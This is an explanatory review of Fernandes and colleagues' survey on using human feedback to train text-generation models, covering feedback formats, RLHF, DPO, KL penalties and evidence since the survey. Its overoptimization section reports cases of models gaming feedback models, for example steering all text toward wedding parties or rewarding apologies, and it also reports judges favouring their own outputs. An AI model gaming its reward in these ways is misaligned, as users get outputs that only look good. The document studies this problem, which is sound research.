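# "Bridging the Gap": Fernandes et al.'s survey of human feedback for natural language generation

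## What the survey is and how it describes feedback

*Bridging the Gap*, by Patrick Fernandes, Aman Madaan and nine colleagues, surveys research that uses human judgements to improve systems that write text. Such systems translate, summarize, answer questions and hold conversations, and the field that builds them is called natural language generation (NLG). The survey defines feedback mathematically, sorts existing methods along four axes and reviews how researchers collect judgements from people. Seven of the eleven authors, including Fernandes, Madaan and Graham Neubig, worked at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the others worked in Lisbon, at Instituto Superior Técnico or for the translation company Unbabel, and André Martins worked for both.

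Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues released the preprint of *Bridging the Gap* on 1 May 2023 and published the journal version in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in December 2023. They also presented the paper at EMNLP 2023, one of the field's main conferences. Both versions use the same definition of feedback and the same four axes, but their conclusions differ.

### Why a language model needs feedback at all

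A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given an input x, it splits the probability of an output y, made up of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, into one factor per word:

P(y | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | w₁, x) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, x) × …

(Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training adjusts the model's parameters to make a very large body of text, mostly scraped from the internet, as probable as possible. This procedure rewards accuracy and harmlessness only to the extent that the scraped text has them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next token on a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

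Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the mismatch by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model trained only to predict the next word, gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began, all of it plausible web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training that included human preferences, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped. Making a model larger does not close the gap by itself. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on human feedback, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

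Traditional automatic metrics for catching bad outputs count how many words an output shares with a reference text. A good paraphrase can score poorly on them, while a translation that reverses the meaning can score well if it shares most of the reference's words. Fernandes and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as the gold standard for many generation tasks. The best-known way to train on it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher on the second model. The survey covers RLHF as one method among several, so it needs a definition of feedback that doesn't assume RLHF.

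### The feedback function

The definition is one line long. Human feedback is a family of functions ℋ, and each member h of the family has the form

h : X × Y₁ × … × Yₙ → F

X is the set of possible inputs, such as documents for a summarizer, source-language sentences for a translator, conversation histories for a chatbot, or images for a captioning system. Each Yᵢ is a slot for one output, and n is the number of outputs the person looks at together. F is the set of answers the person can give. If an annotator reads one reply and marks it good or bad, then n = 1 and F = {0, 1}. According to a footnote, x may be empty when a judgement needs no input, such as whether a sentence is fluent.

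The definition is general because it does not restrict F, which can contain numbers, orderings, comments or corrected sentences. Choosing a feedback format means choosing n and F.

The definition requires at least one output to judge. Under it, a person who writes a model answer from scratch has given no feedback, although such demonstrations are the first stage of training in Ouyang and colleagues. A later review, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), counts as a feedback type any kind of interaction through which a person conveys something about their preferences. That definition is broader but harder to write down than the function, which specifies exactly what an engineer should store for each judgement: the input, the outputs shown and the answer.

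### Four axes

The survey adds a classification on top of the function. In the preprint, Fernandes and colleagues introduce each axis as a question and show the branches in a tree diagram.

| Axis | Question | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Format | What form does the judgement take? | Numerical; ranking; natural language; others |
| Objective | What should the feedback improve? | Helpfulness (task performance, instruction-following); harmlessness |
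| Use | When does the feedback enter the system? | Training (feedback-based imitation learning, joint-feedback modelling, reinforcement learning); decoding (reranking, feedback-conditioning) |
| Modelling | Does a model stand in for the human judge? | None; feedback model; AI feedback |

Decoding means producing an output from a trained model without changing its parameters. A feedback model learns to predict human judgements, while AI feedback consists of a language model's own judgements.

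Two entries in the diagram show how the axes distinguish similar papers. Kreutzer and colleagues improved a translation system in 2018, and Stiennon and colleagues improved a summarizer in 2020. Both aimed at task performance and used reinforcement learning, so sorting papers by algorithm would group them together. But the translation work used numerical feedback directly, while the summarization work collected rankings and trained a feedback model on them. The translation system can therefore learn only from outputs that people have judged, whereas the summarizer can get a score for any output it produces, though that score is a prediction.

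The axes are less independent than they look in a table. A five-star rating can go directly into an optimization procedure, but a written comment needs another step first, so the choice of format limits how the feedback can be used. The modelling axis also combines two separate questions: whether a prediction replaces the judgement, and whether the judge is a person.

### What each format gains and loses

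A single number is the simplest format. Kreutzer and colleagues asked people to rate translations from one to five stars and averaged the ratings; other researchers asked only whether a reply was good. Numbers are easy to optimize and put outputs for different inputs on a common scale. But Fernandes and colleagues note that reducing a complex text to one score can be a hard and ill-defined task for annotators, which makes collection costly and the results variable, and that two outputs of similar quality may get the same score.

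Ranking avoids the scale. The annotator puts n outputs in order, and F becomes Sₙ, the set of all orderings of n items, with or without ties. Fernandes and colleagues judge this easier to collect than scores. It is also efficient: Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at a time, and since a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, one screen yielded between 6 and 36 of them. (The comparisons from one screen are far from independent. When the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the feedback model overfitted in a single pass.)

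A ranking shows which answer an annotator preferred, but not by how much or whether either answer was good. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in such data is often just the less bad of the two. Scores can be converted into a ranking, but the ranking doesn't contain enough information to recover them. Some interfaces restore part of this information by letting annotators record how strongly they prefer one response. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected such graded preferences, dropped the weakest ones and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. The loss of information was therefore partly a training decision rather than a limit on what people could express. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book still describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings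 often kept as side information.

With natural language feedback, F is text. In 2017 work by Li and colleagues, people responded to a question-answering system with praise or criticism, and sometimes with the right answer or a hint. A comment can locate a fault, explain it and propose a repair, none of which fits in a score or a ranking. But nobody can average comments such as "too long" and "misses the point". Lambert says natural language feedback gives a richer learning signal but is more complicated to collect, and lists it among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail.

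Multi-aspect feedback is more detailed than a single score but less detailed than a written comment. The annotator gives d separate scores, so F is ℝᵈ, the set of lists of d numbers. In the survey's example, a text that also warns about ethics is summarized as "AI can change industries". The summary gets 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance. According to a written comment on the same summary, the relevance score is lower because the ethical concerns are missing. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models with one overall rating from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no questions about things such as invented facts, violent content and harmful advice. Separate scores distinguish faults that a single number would combine. If the training method needs a single number, someone has to decide how much weight to give each score.

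The last two formats come from translation. In a post-edit, the annotator corrects the output with small changes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in the text and record its type and severity. Fernandes and colleagues call MQM the standard for evaluating translation quality and list it among the formats that researchers had not yet fully used to improve generation.

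### One bad translation, judged several ways

The survey's main illustration uses the Portuguese sentence "A melhor comida do mundo é a portuguesa" ("The best food in the world is Portuguese"). A machine translates it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese", and Fernandes and colleagues show three judgements of this translation.

The first is a score of 0.7. The number alone doesn't show where the translation went wrong or whether the problem is grammar or meaning. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the score also seems high for a translation that means the opposite of its source.

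The second is an MQM annotation: "worst" is a major error of accuracy, and "are" is a minor error of fluency. Now the two faults are separate and one is plainly graver. To get a total, the evaluator attaches a weight to each severity and adds up. The weights are a convention on top of the annotation. A common one charges five points for a major error and one for a minor error, which gives

penalty = (1 × 5) + (1 × 1) = 6

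The third judgement is a post-edit that changes "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is". Unlike the annotation, it provides the correct sentence, which a system can train on directly, but it doesn't show how severe each error is.

The difference matters once a system starts to improve. Suppose one new version fixes only the grammar and another fixes only the meaning.

| Translation | Words matching the corrected sentence | Edits still needed | MQM penalty |
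|---|---|---|---|
| The worst food in the world are Portuguese | 6 of 8 | 2 | 6 |
| The worst food in the world is Portuguese | 7 of 8 | 1 | 5 |
| The best food in the world are Portuguese | 7 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

Word overlap and edit counts score the two half-repaired versions equally, though one still insults Portuguese cooking and the other has a grammatical slip. MQM scores them four points apart. A person ranking the pair would very likely put the third sentence above the second, but the ranking would not record how far above. MQM does best in this comparison, but it also requires the most from annotators, who need professional training and must make a decision about every error.

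### Helpful, harmless and, mostly, not honest

The survey's second axis is the purpose of the feedback. Fernandes and colleagues take their categories from Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who split alignment (making a language model behave as people want) into helpfulness and harmlessness. A model must do its task well to be helpful, though that alone is not enough, so the survey counts most feedback on translation and summary quality as feedback on helpfulness, along with feedback on following instructions. Harmlessness covers outputs that a system should not produce, such as toxic text or dangerous information.

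Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply. Feedback models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score around chance, so these models must have learned partly opposite preferences from the two kinds of data. For example, a polite refusal often wins a comparison for harmlessness but loses one for helpfulness.

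It is less clear how deep the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness goes. Feedback models trained on a mixture of both datasets learned to judge both qualities, and larger models were less affected by the proportions of the mixture. Bai and colleagues also suspected a problem with their procedure. Because crowdworkers always continued with the worse reply, the harmlessness conversations moved towards bad behaviour and contained few examples of handling a hard request well. The team recommended that others have crowdworkers continue with the better reply when collecting such data. Some of the measured trade-off may therefore come from the dataset rather than the goals themselves. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same company, used human feedback only for helpfulness. Fernandes and colleagues report that feedback from language models then increased harmlessness without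 reducing helpfulness.

Honesty was the third goal in the scheme that both Bai's and Ouyang's teams inherited. The survey sets it aside in a footnote because none of the works it reviews tackles honesty directly. This is roughly fair. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not focus on honesty and that techniques other than pure human feedback might work better. They did tell crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. When the team tested its feedback model on an independent set of comparisons, the model made three confident mistakes, all failures of honesty in which it rated a polished reply with subtle errors above one that admitted ignorance.

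The feedback function h suggests a deeper reason for the omission. Ouyang and colleagues observe that honesty is a relation between a model's output and what the model "believes". Nobody could observe those beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements are correct. In the survey, h takes an input and some outputs, which a careful annotator can check against the world. It does not take the model's internal state as an argument, so no choice of F would make h a direct judgement of honesty.

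Judging harm poses a milder version of the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues initially asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. For example, toxic sentences that would be harmful coming from a chatbot are useful for training a toxicity detector. The team instead asked narrower questions that labellers could answer from the text alone, such as whether it contained violent content.

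### Two cases that strain the definition

A function returns one value for each set of arguments, so a single h cannot describe two annotators who read the same pair of summaries and prefer different ones. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this and call their framing a simplification. Such disagreement is fairly common. Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

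Averaging produces a single value but discards the disagreement. A translation that ten people all give three stars has the same mean as one that splits them evenly between one star and five. With rankings, the majority preference can fail to form an order at all. If three annotators rank the summaries A, B and C as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No element of Sₙ represents this cycle.

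The survey partly addresses this in its later discussion of variance, where each of K annotators gets a separate function, h₁ to h_K. Separate functions preserve the disagreement, but a system that maximizes feedback needs a single quantity to maximize, so somebody must still decide how much weight to give each function. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as a signal among the field's open questions.

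The other hard case is active learning, in which the learning system chooses which examples a person should judge, typically those for which its predictions are least certain. Fernandes and colleagues explicitly exclude it, along with other methods in which models learn by interacting with people. The notation explains the exclusion, because h describes the person's answer once the input and outputs are fixed, and there is no symbol for the decision to ask.

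In practice, some of the surveyed systems cross this boundary. A 2018 summarization system by Gao, Meyer and Gurevych combines active preference learning with reinforcement learning. A 2019 chatbot by Hancock and colleagues estimates how satisfied its conversation partner is and asks for feedback when the estimate falls below a threshold. The partner's reply fits the definition of feedback, but the rule for when to ask falls outside it, even though that rule determines what the chatbot can learn from.

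Results from Bai and colleagues indicate that this omission matters. They retrained their models about once a week and had crowdworkers compare responses from the newest ones. The workers answered the same question each time, so in the survey's terms h stayed the same and only the outputs changed. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, and the advantage remained in a controlled comparison that kept the dataset size fixed.

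## How feedback is used in training and in generating text

Fernandes and colleagues organize the central part of their survey by combining two of the four axes, modelling and use.

| | During training | During decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback used directly | Imitation; joint-feedback modelling; reinforcement learning | Memory of past feedback; iterative refinement |
| Feedback model | Joint-feedback modelling; reinforcement learning | Reranking |

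The lower row has no imitation, although nothing in the mathematics stops an engineer from training on whichever outputs a feedback model scores highest.

### Three ways to train on judgements directly

If the judgement is a number, training aims to find parameters θ that maximize the average score people would give the model's outputs. But h represents a person's judgement, so it can't be differentiated, and every evaluation costs money. The three training routes handle these two problems differently.

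Imitation keeps only the outputs that people approved and trains on them as if they were model answers, minimizing the sum of

L(θ) = −log pθ(y | x)

over the approved pairs. In this way Li and colleagues trained a dialogue system on the answers that people had marked correct. Written comments can also feed this route, with an extra step. Scheurer and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had a language model rewrite its summaries in the light of human comments, then fine-tuned it on the best rewrites. With only 100 comments, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, against 44% when the team fine-tuned on the initial summaries. The drawback of imitation is that it ignores everything people rejected.

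Joint-feedback modelling uses the rejected outputs too. The model learns the probability of an output together with the feedback f that it received:

L(θ) = −log pθ(y, f | x) = −log pθ(f | y, x) − log pθ(y | x)

The first term on the right trains the model to predict what people will think of an output, and the second trains it to produce that output. Some researchers keep only the first term, as Li and colleagues did when they trained a question-answering model to predict its teacher's comments. Applying the second term to every output would also make bad outputs more likely. Google avoided this by training its dialogue model LaMDA to generate only the high-quality responses but to predict the ratings of all of them. According to the preprint by Fernandes and colleagues, LaMDA then filtered candidate responses during decoding, using the safety predictions it had learned to make in training.

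Both versions of the survey print this factorization with a plus sign before log pθ(y | x), where there should be a minus sign. For example, if an output has probability 0.1 and its feedback has probability 0.5 given the output, the joint probability is 0.05 and the loss should be 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.00. The printed formula gives 0.69 − 2.30 = −1.61, and minimizing it would make the recorded outputs less likely.

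Another variant conditions the model on the feedback, using the loss −log pθ(y | f, x). The model learns which outputs go with which judgements, and at run time the engineer supplies the judgement they want the output to receive. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) applies both ideas to translation, with one system that is prompted for high quality and another that learns to judge its own translations.

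Reinforcement learning maximizes the average score itself. For a given input, that average is the sum of pθ(y | x) h(x, y) over all outputs. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives the REINFORCE rule:

∇J(θ) = E[h(x, y) ∇log pθ(y | x)]

The rule needs the value of h but not its derivative. The engineer samples an output, gets a judgement and changes the output's log-probability in proportion to that judgement. If judgements are only 1 or 0, rejected outputs contribute nothing to the update, which is then the same as training the model to imitate freshly sampled, approved outputs. A score of −1 for rejected outputs would lower their probability.

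REINFORCE is designed to learn from outputs of the current model, which changes with every update. People can't judge new outputs fast enough to keep up, so researchers working with direct feedback have usually trained models on logs of past feedback. Jaques and colleagues, for example, used Q-learning, an algorithm that can learn from an earlier version's data, to train a chatbot on users' past reactions.

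### Using feedback without retraining

Many people who use a language model cannot change its parameters, but they can keep a memory of past feedback. When a new input arrives, the system searches the memory for similar inputs and adds the comments on them to the prompt. Madaan and colleagues stored the comments as plain text, and Tandon and colleagues stored them as vectors. This works only to the extent that a comment about one input applies to another, as "be briefer" usually does and "the date is wrong" rarely does.

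In iterative refinement, a user comments on a draft and the model revises it, repeating until the user is satisfied. Each comment improves only that answer unless the system also stores it, which is one reason to combine refinement with stored feedback.

### Replacing the person with a model

The survey writes a feedback model as ĥ, a function that returns a number for an input and an output. If people gave ratings, engineers can train it on the squared difference between its prediction and the rating. Rankings contain no target number, so they need an assumption about how hidden scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows for outputs with rewards r₁ and r₂:

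P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training should make the observed choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into a loss to minimize, with y⁺ for the preferred output and y⁻ for the other:

L = −log σ(ĥ(x, y⁺) − ĥ(x, y⁻))

Suppose the feedback model assigns rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 to two summaries. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(1.5 − 0.5) ≈ 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first summary and 1.31 if they prefer the second.

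The second sign error is in this loss, the survey's Equation 10. Both versions omit the minus sign, although the text says to minimize the loss. Without the sign, the two losses become −0.31 and −1.31, so training would reward the model for getting the order wrong, and reward it more for being more confident. The survey takes the loss from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained its model to predict the log odds that a summary is the better one. The text around both errors describes the right procedure, so they are probably slips, but anyone who copies the equations into code will train a model in the wrong direction.

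The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that pairwise data can identify only relative rewards. A reward of 1.5 therefore doesn't show that the summary is good.

### The KL penalty

A feedback model's scores are reliable only for outputs similar to those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning can move the language model away from them. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model p₀. The penalized score of a single output is

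r(x, y) − β log[pθ(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

The average of that log ratio over the new model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaging the whole expression gives the objective that most RLHF systems of the period maximized:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(pθ ‖ p₀)

The survey calls its regularization term a KL term but prints only the log ratio, which is the version for one output.

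In the same example, suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the first summary by 12 and that of the second by 1. The first summary is now about 160,000 times as likely as it was under the original model, and the second is about 2.7 times as likely.

| | Reward | Log ratio | Penalty | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 1.5 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Second summary | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

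The order has reversed, though the feedback model still prefers the first summary. The objective's known solution explains why:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms shows that at the optimum every output has the same penalized score, β log Z(x). With a reward difference of 1, the log ratios should therefore differ by 1/0.1 = 10. Here they differ by 11, so training has overshot slightly and the next updates should move some probability back to the second summary.

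Reranking uses the feedback model without this training. The system samples several candidates and returns the one with the highest score. This takes more computation, because the system must generate and score all the candidates for every request. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) instead uses a quality model during the search to score partial translations as the system builds them.

### Overoptimization

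While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team over-optimized a GPT model against a feedback model that scored positive sentiment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), descriptions of wedding parties got unusually high scores, so the language model steered every text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another feedback model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

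Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the effect. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" feedback model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n samples, and tracked how the gold model scored the outputs.

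The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fitted the curves:

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Past that point, outputs get worse as their proxy scores improve. Gao's team chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

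Fernandes and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and reranking led to similar levels of overoptimization. This is roughly true if one plots the gold score against the proxy score. The methods look very different if one plots it against KL divergence, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same improvement. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n reranking.

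The survey also presents overoptimization as the main reason for the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. The survey cites their study as finding that feedback models trained on fewer than 1,000 comparisons performed at about chance, but the study puts the threshold at around 2,000.

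Because the gold model is itself a feedback model, the experiment can't show what happens when labels differ from what people want. An earlier translation study by the survey's first author and colleagues, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022), includes human ratings. The researchers generated up to 200 candidate translations per sentence and reranked them in several ways. One reranker used only COMET-QE, a feedback model that scores a translation without a reference. Another combined four such models with the translation system's own probabilities, using weights tuned to maximize COMET, a related metric that does use references. Annotators rated the results from 1 to 5.

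| Language pair and model | No reranking | COMET-QE alone | Tuned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 |
| English–Russian, large | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| English–German, small | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 |
| English–French, small | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 |

Reranking by COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating on all four datasets. The tuned combination raised both, though the gain in human ratings was statistically significant only for the small models. In an MQM evaluation of the Russian translations, annotators found 49 critical errors without reranking, 80 with COMET-QE alone and 45 with the tuned combination. The tuned system's overall MQM score was clearly better than the baseline's, although their five-point ratings had barely differed.

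These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, but the problem has outlasted them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Allowing the model to move further helps only until K reaches about log M. More data helps too, but slowly: by this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fits almost as well as growth in proportion to its square root, so the exact shape is less certain than the slowness. The team has not yet tested the law with human preferences or by actually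 training a language model against the proxies.

Collecting fresh feedback during training also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new feedback model for each, adds an improvement proportional to log k. Going from two rounds to four would then help only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Other researchers average several feedback models or penalize uncertain scores. However, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that feedback models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much averaging helps.

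### Two kinds of AI feedback

Fernandes and colleagues divide feedback from language models into self AI feedback, in which a model critiques and improves its own output, and external AI feedback, in which a separate model provides the critique. The external model can be small and specialized if there is enough feedback to train it.

The boundary is blurry, and the survey cites *Constitutional AI* on both sides of it. In one part of that method, a model revises its own harmful responses, which is self feedback. In another, a language model compares pairs of responses, and its comparisons train a separate preference model.

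Using a second model also doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reviews studies which found that language-model judges give higher ratings to their own outputs, partly because the text is familiar to them, and to models trained on data from related models. How two models were trained may predict their shared errors better than whether they are the same model.

### Where direct preference optimization belongs

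Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the hardest case for the survey's division. Rafailov and colleagues start from the solution of the KL-penalized objective and rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the language model:

r(x, y) = β log[p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. Replacing p* with the model in training gives

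L = −log σ(β log[pθ(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[pθ(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)])

This is the earlier pairwise loss, except that β times the log ratio replaces the feedback model's score. In the earlier example, log ratios of 12 and 1 give implicit rewards of 1.2 and 0.1, a preference probability of 0.75 and a loss of 0.29. Training uses only the recorded comparisons, so it doesn't require a separate feedback model or sampling new outputs.

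The survey classifies DPO as joint-feedback modelling, a direct use of human feedback. This is reasonable because DPO trains the generator on human rankings, and its loss measures how well the generator predicts them, much like the first term of the joint loss. But an ordinary feedback predictor could improve without changing what the model writes, whereas DPO computes its predictions from the model's generation probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun similarly call DPO a one-stage method, in contrast to RLHF, which uses a separate reward model.

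On the other hand, the log ratio assigns a number to each pair of input and output, and training fits those numbers to human preferences, so it meets the survey's definition of a feedback model. Rafailov's team likewise describes a single network that represents both the language model and the reward.

The classification matters because direct methods also overoptimize, and the survey suggests otherwise by discussing overoptimization only as a problem of feedback models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold score and found that DPO and related methods follow the curve Gao's team had fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. An entry for implicit feedback models on the survey's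 modelling axis would describe DPO better than "none" does.

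## The survey's conclusions and the evidence since

Fernandes and colleagues ended the preprint with three conclusions. First, researchers were underusing most feedback formats, including natural language. Second, the benefit seemed to come from the feedback itself rather than the method for using it. Third, it was unclear how much human feedback models needed, if any. The journal version keeps the first two conclusions but replaces the third with the claim that collecting reliable judgements from annotators takes more effort. Later experiments provide evidence about all four claims, but better evidence about some than others.

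### Feedback or method?

The claim that feedback matters more than method rested on a few comparisons. Rafailov's and Yuan's teams had reported that training directly on preferences could match or beat RLHF, and Gao's team had found reranking comparable to reinforcement learning. The survey also includes contrary evidence from Glaese and colleagues, who got better preference rates and fewer rule violations from reinforcement learning than from imitating approved dialogues. Such comparisons can show that two methods perform alike, but showing that feedback matters more requires varying both the feedback and the method. Both versions of the survey say that a large comparison was still missing.

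Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came close to supplying one. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a model that had learned only from demonstrations, and scored each trained version on 11 benchmarks. First they trained the model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. Then they compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, on five of those datasets, using the same data for both methods. The starting model averaged 56.8.

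| What the team changed | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Preference dataset, all 14 | Ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Preference dataset, without the two from Chatbot Arena | Ranged from 56.2 to 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, five datasets | +0.7 on average, +1.2 at most |
| 13B to 70B feedback model, PPO on the best dataset | +0.6 |

The figures in their abstract are more striking. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO improved mathematics by up to 2.5% and general domains by up to 1.2%. But the 8% is measured against the model before any preference training, whereas the PPO figures compare two trained models. The ranges in the table are a fairer comparison, and they still show the choice of dataset mattering several times more than the choice of algorithm. However, the averages hide some trade-offs. PPO gained 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety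 but lost 2.5 in truthfulness, so the algorithm could matter a good deal to someone building a coding assistant.

The datasets also differ in size, prompts and responses, so "better data" need not mean better judgements. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate some of these factors. They used a feedback model to grade several responses to each prompt, then built datasets with good or mediocre preferred responses and wide or narrow quality gaps between preferred and rejected responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset and evaluated it mainly on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers and corrects the score for length.

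Better preferred responses raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed about the same. Widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the team kept the preferred responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. In comparisons where the preferred responses were also somewhat better, a wider gap came with a gain of 3.0 to 4.6 points.

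The mathematics of DPO helps explain this. For one pair of responses, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β σ(r⁻ − r⁺) [∇log pθ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log pθ(y⁻ | x)]

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. If β is small, both rewards are close to zero and the σ factor is about ½. Now suppose the rejected responses are fresh samples from the model itself. The average of ∇log pθ over a model's own samples is always zero, so the second term in the brackets drops out. This leaves −(β/2) ∇log pθ(y⁺ | x), which is the gradient for imitating the preferred responses, scaled by a constant. (The next-order term is a small KL penalty.) In an experiment of this kind, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain imitation 35.8, up from 12.7 before training.

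So the benefit may come less from the comparison than from the good text it picks out. The judge still matters, because somebody has to identify that text. Ivison and colleagues found that the quality of the preference judgements mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. The two findings are consistent if a better judge helps mainly by choosing better responses from the same pool.

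Newer work narrows the claim. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports on about 240 training runs with eight algorithms, 20 variants of DPO and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Changing the loss function moved results by about 1 percentage point, changing the broader training paradigm by about 10, and changing the model's size by about 50. The ranking of algorithms also changed with model size, task and scoring method. All the runs used one model family and synthetic preferences.

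The best way to choose which responses to label can also depend on the training algorithm. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several selection methods. The two best stayed near the top under DPO and two related algorithms, but a simpler method that always compared the same two models worked well mainly with DPO.

The survey was largely right about preference pairs, where choosing between DPO and similar methods matters little. But its claim covers all feedback, and the method matters much more when the feedback is text.

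### Written comments and other detailed feedback

The survey's list of datasets supports its conclusion that researchers underused expressive feedback formats. Only one of the six datasets in the journal version contains written comments. The preprint adds that people would rather give richer feedback than labels.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a richer format can help in principle. In one example, a learner must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with |S| options for each step. The paper measures the difficulty of learning by the transfer eluder dimension, roughly the number of attempts that can still teach the learner something new about the reward. The last column ignores constant factors.

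| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | \|S\|ᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| The correction of that step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct chain | constant | 1 |

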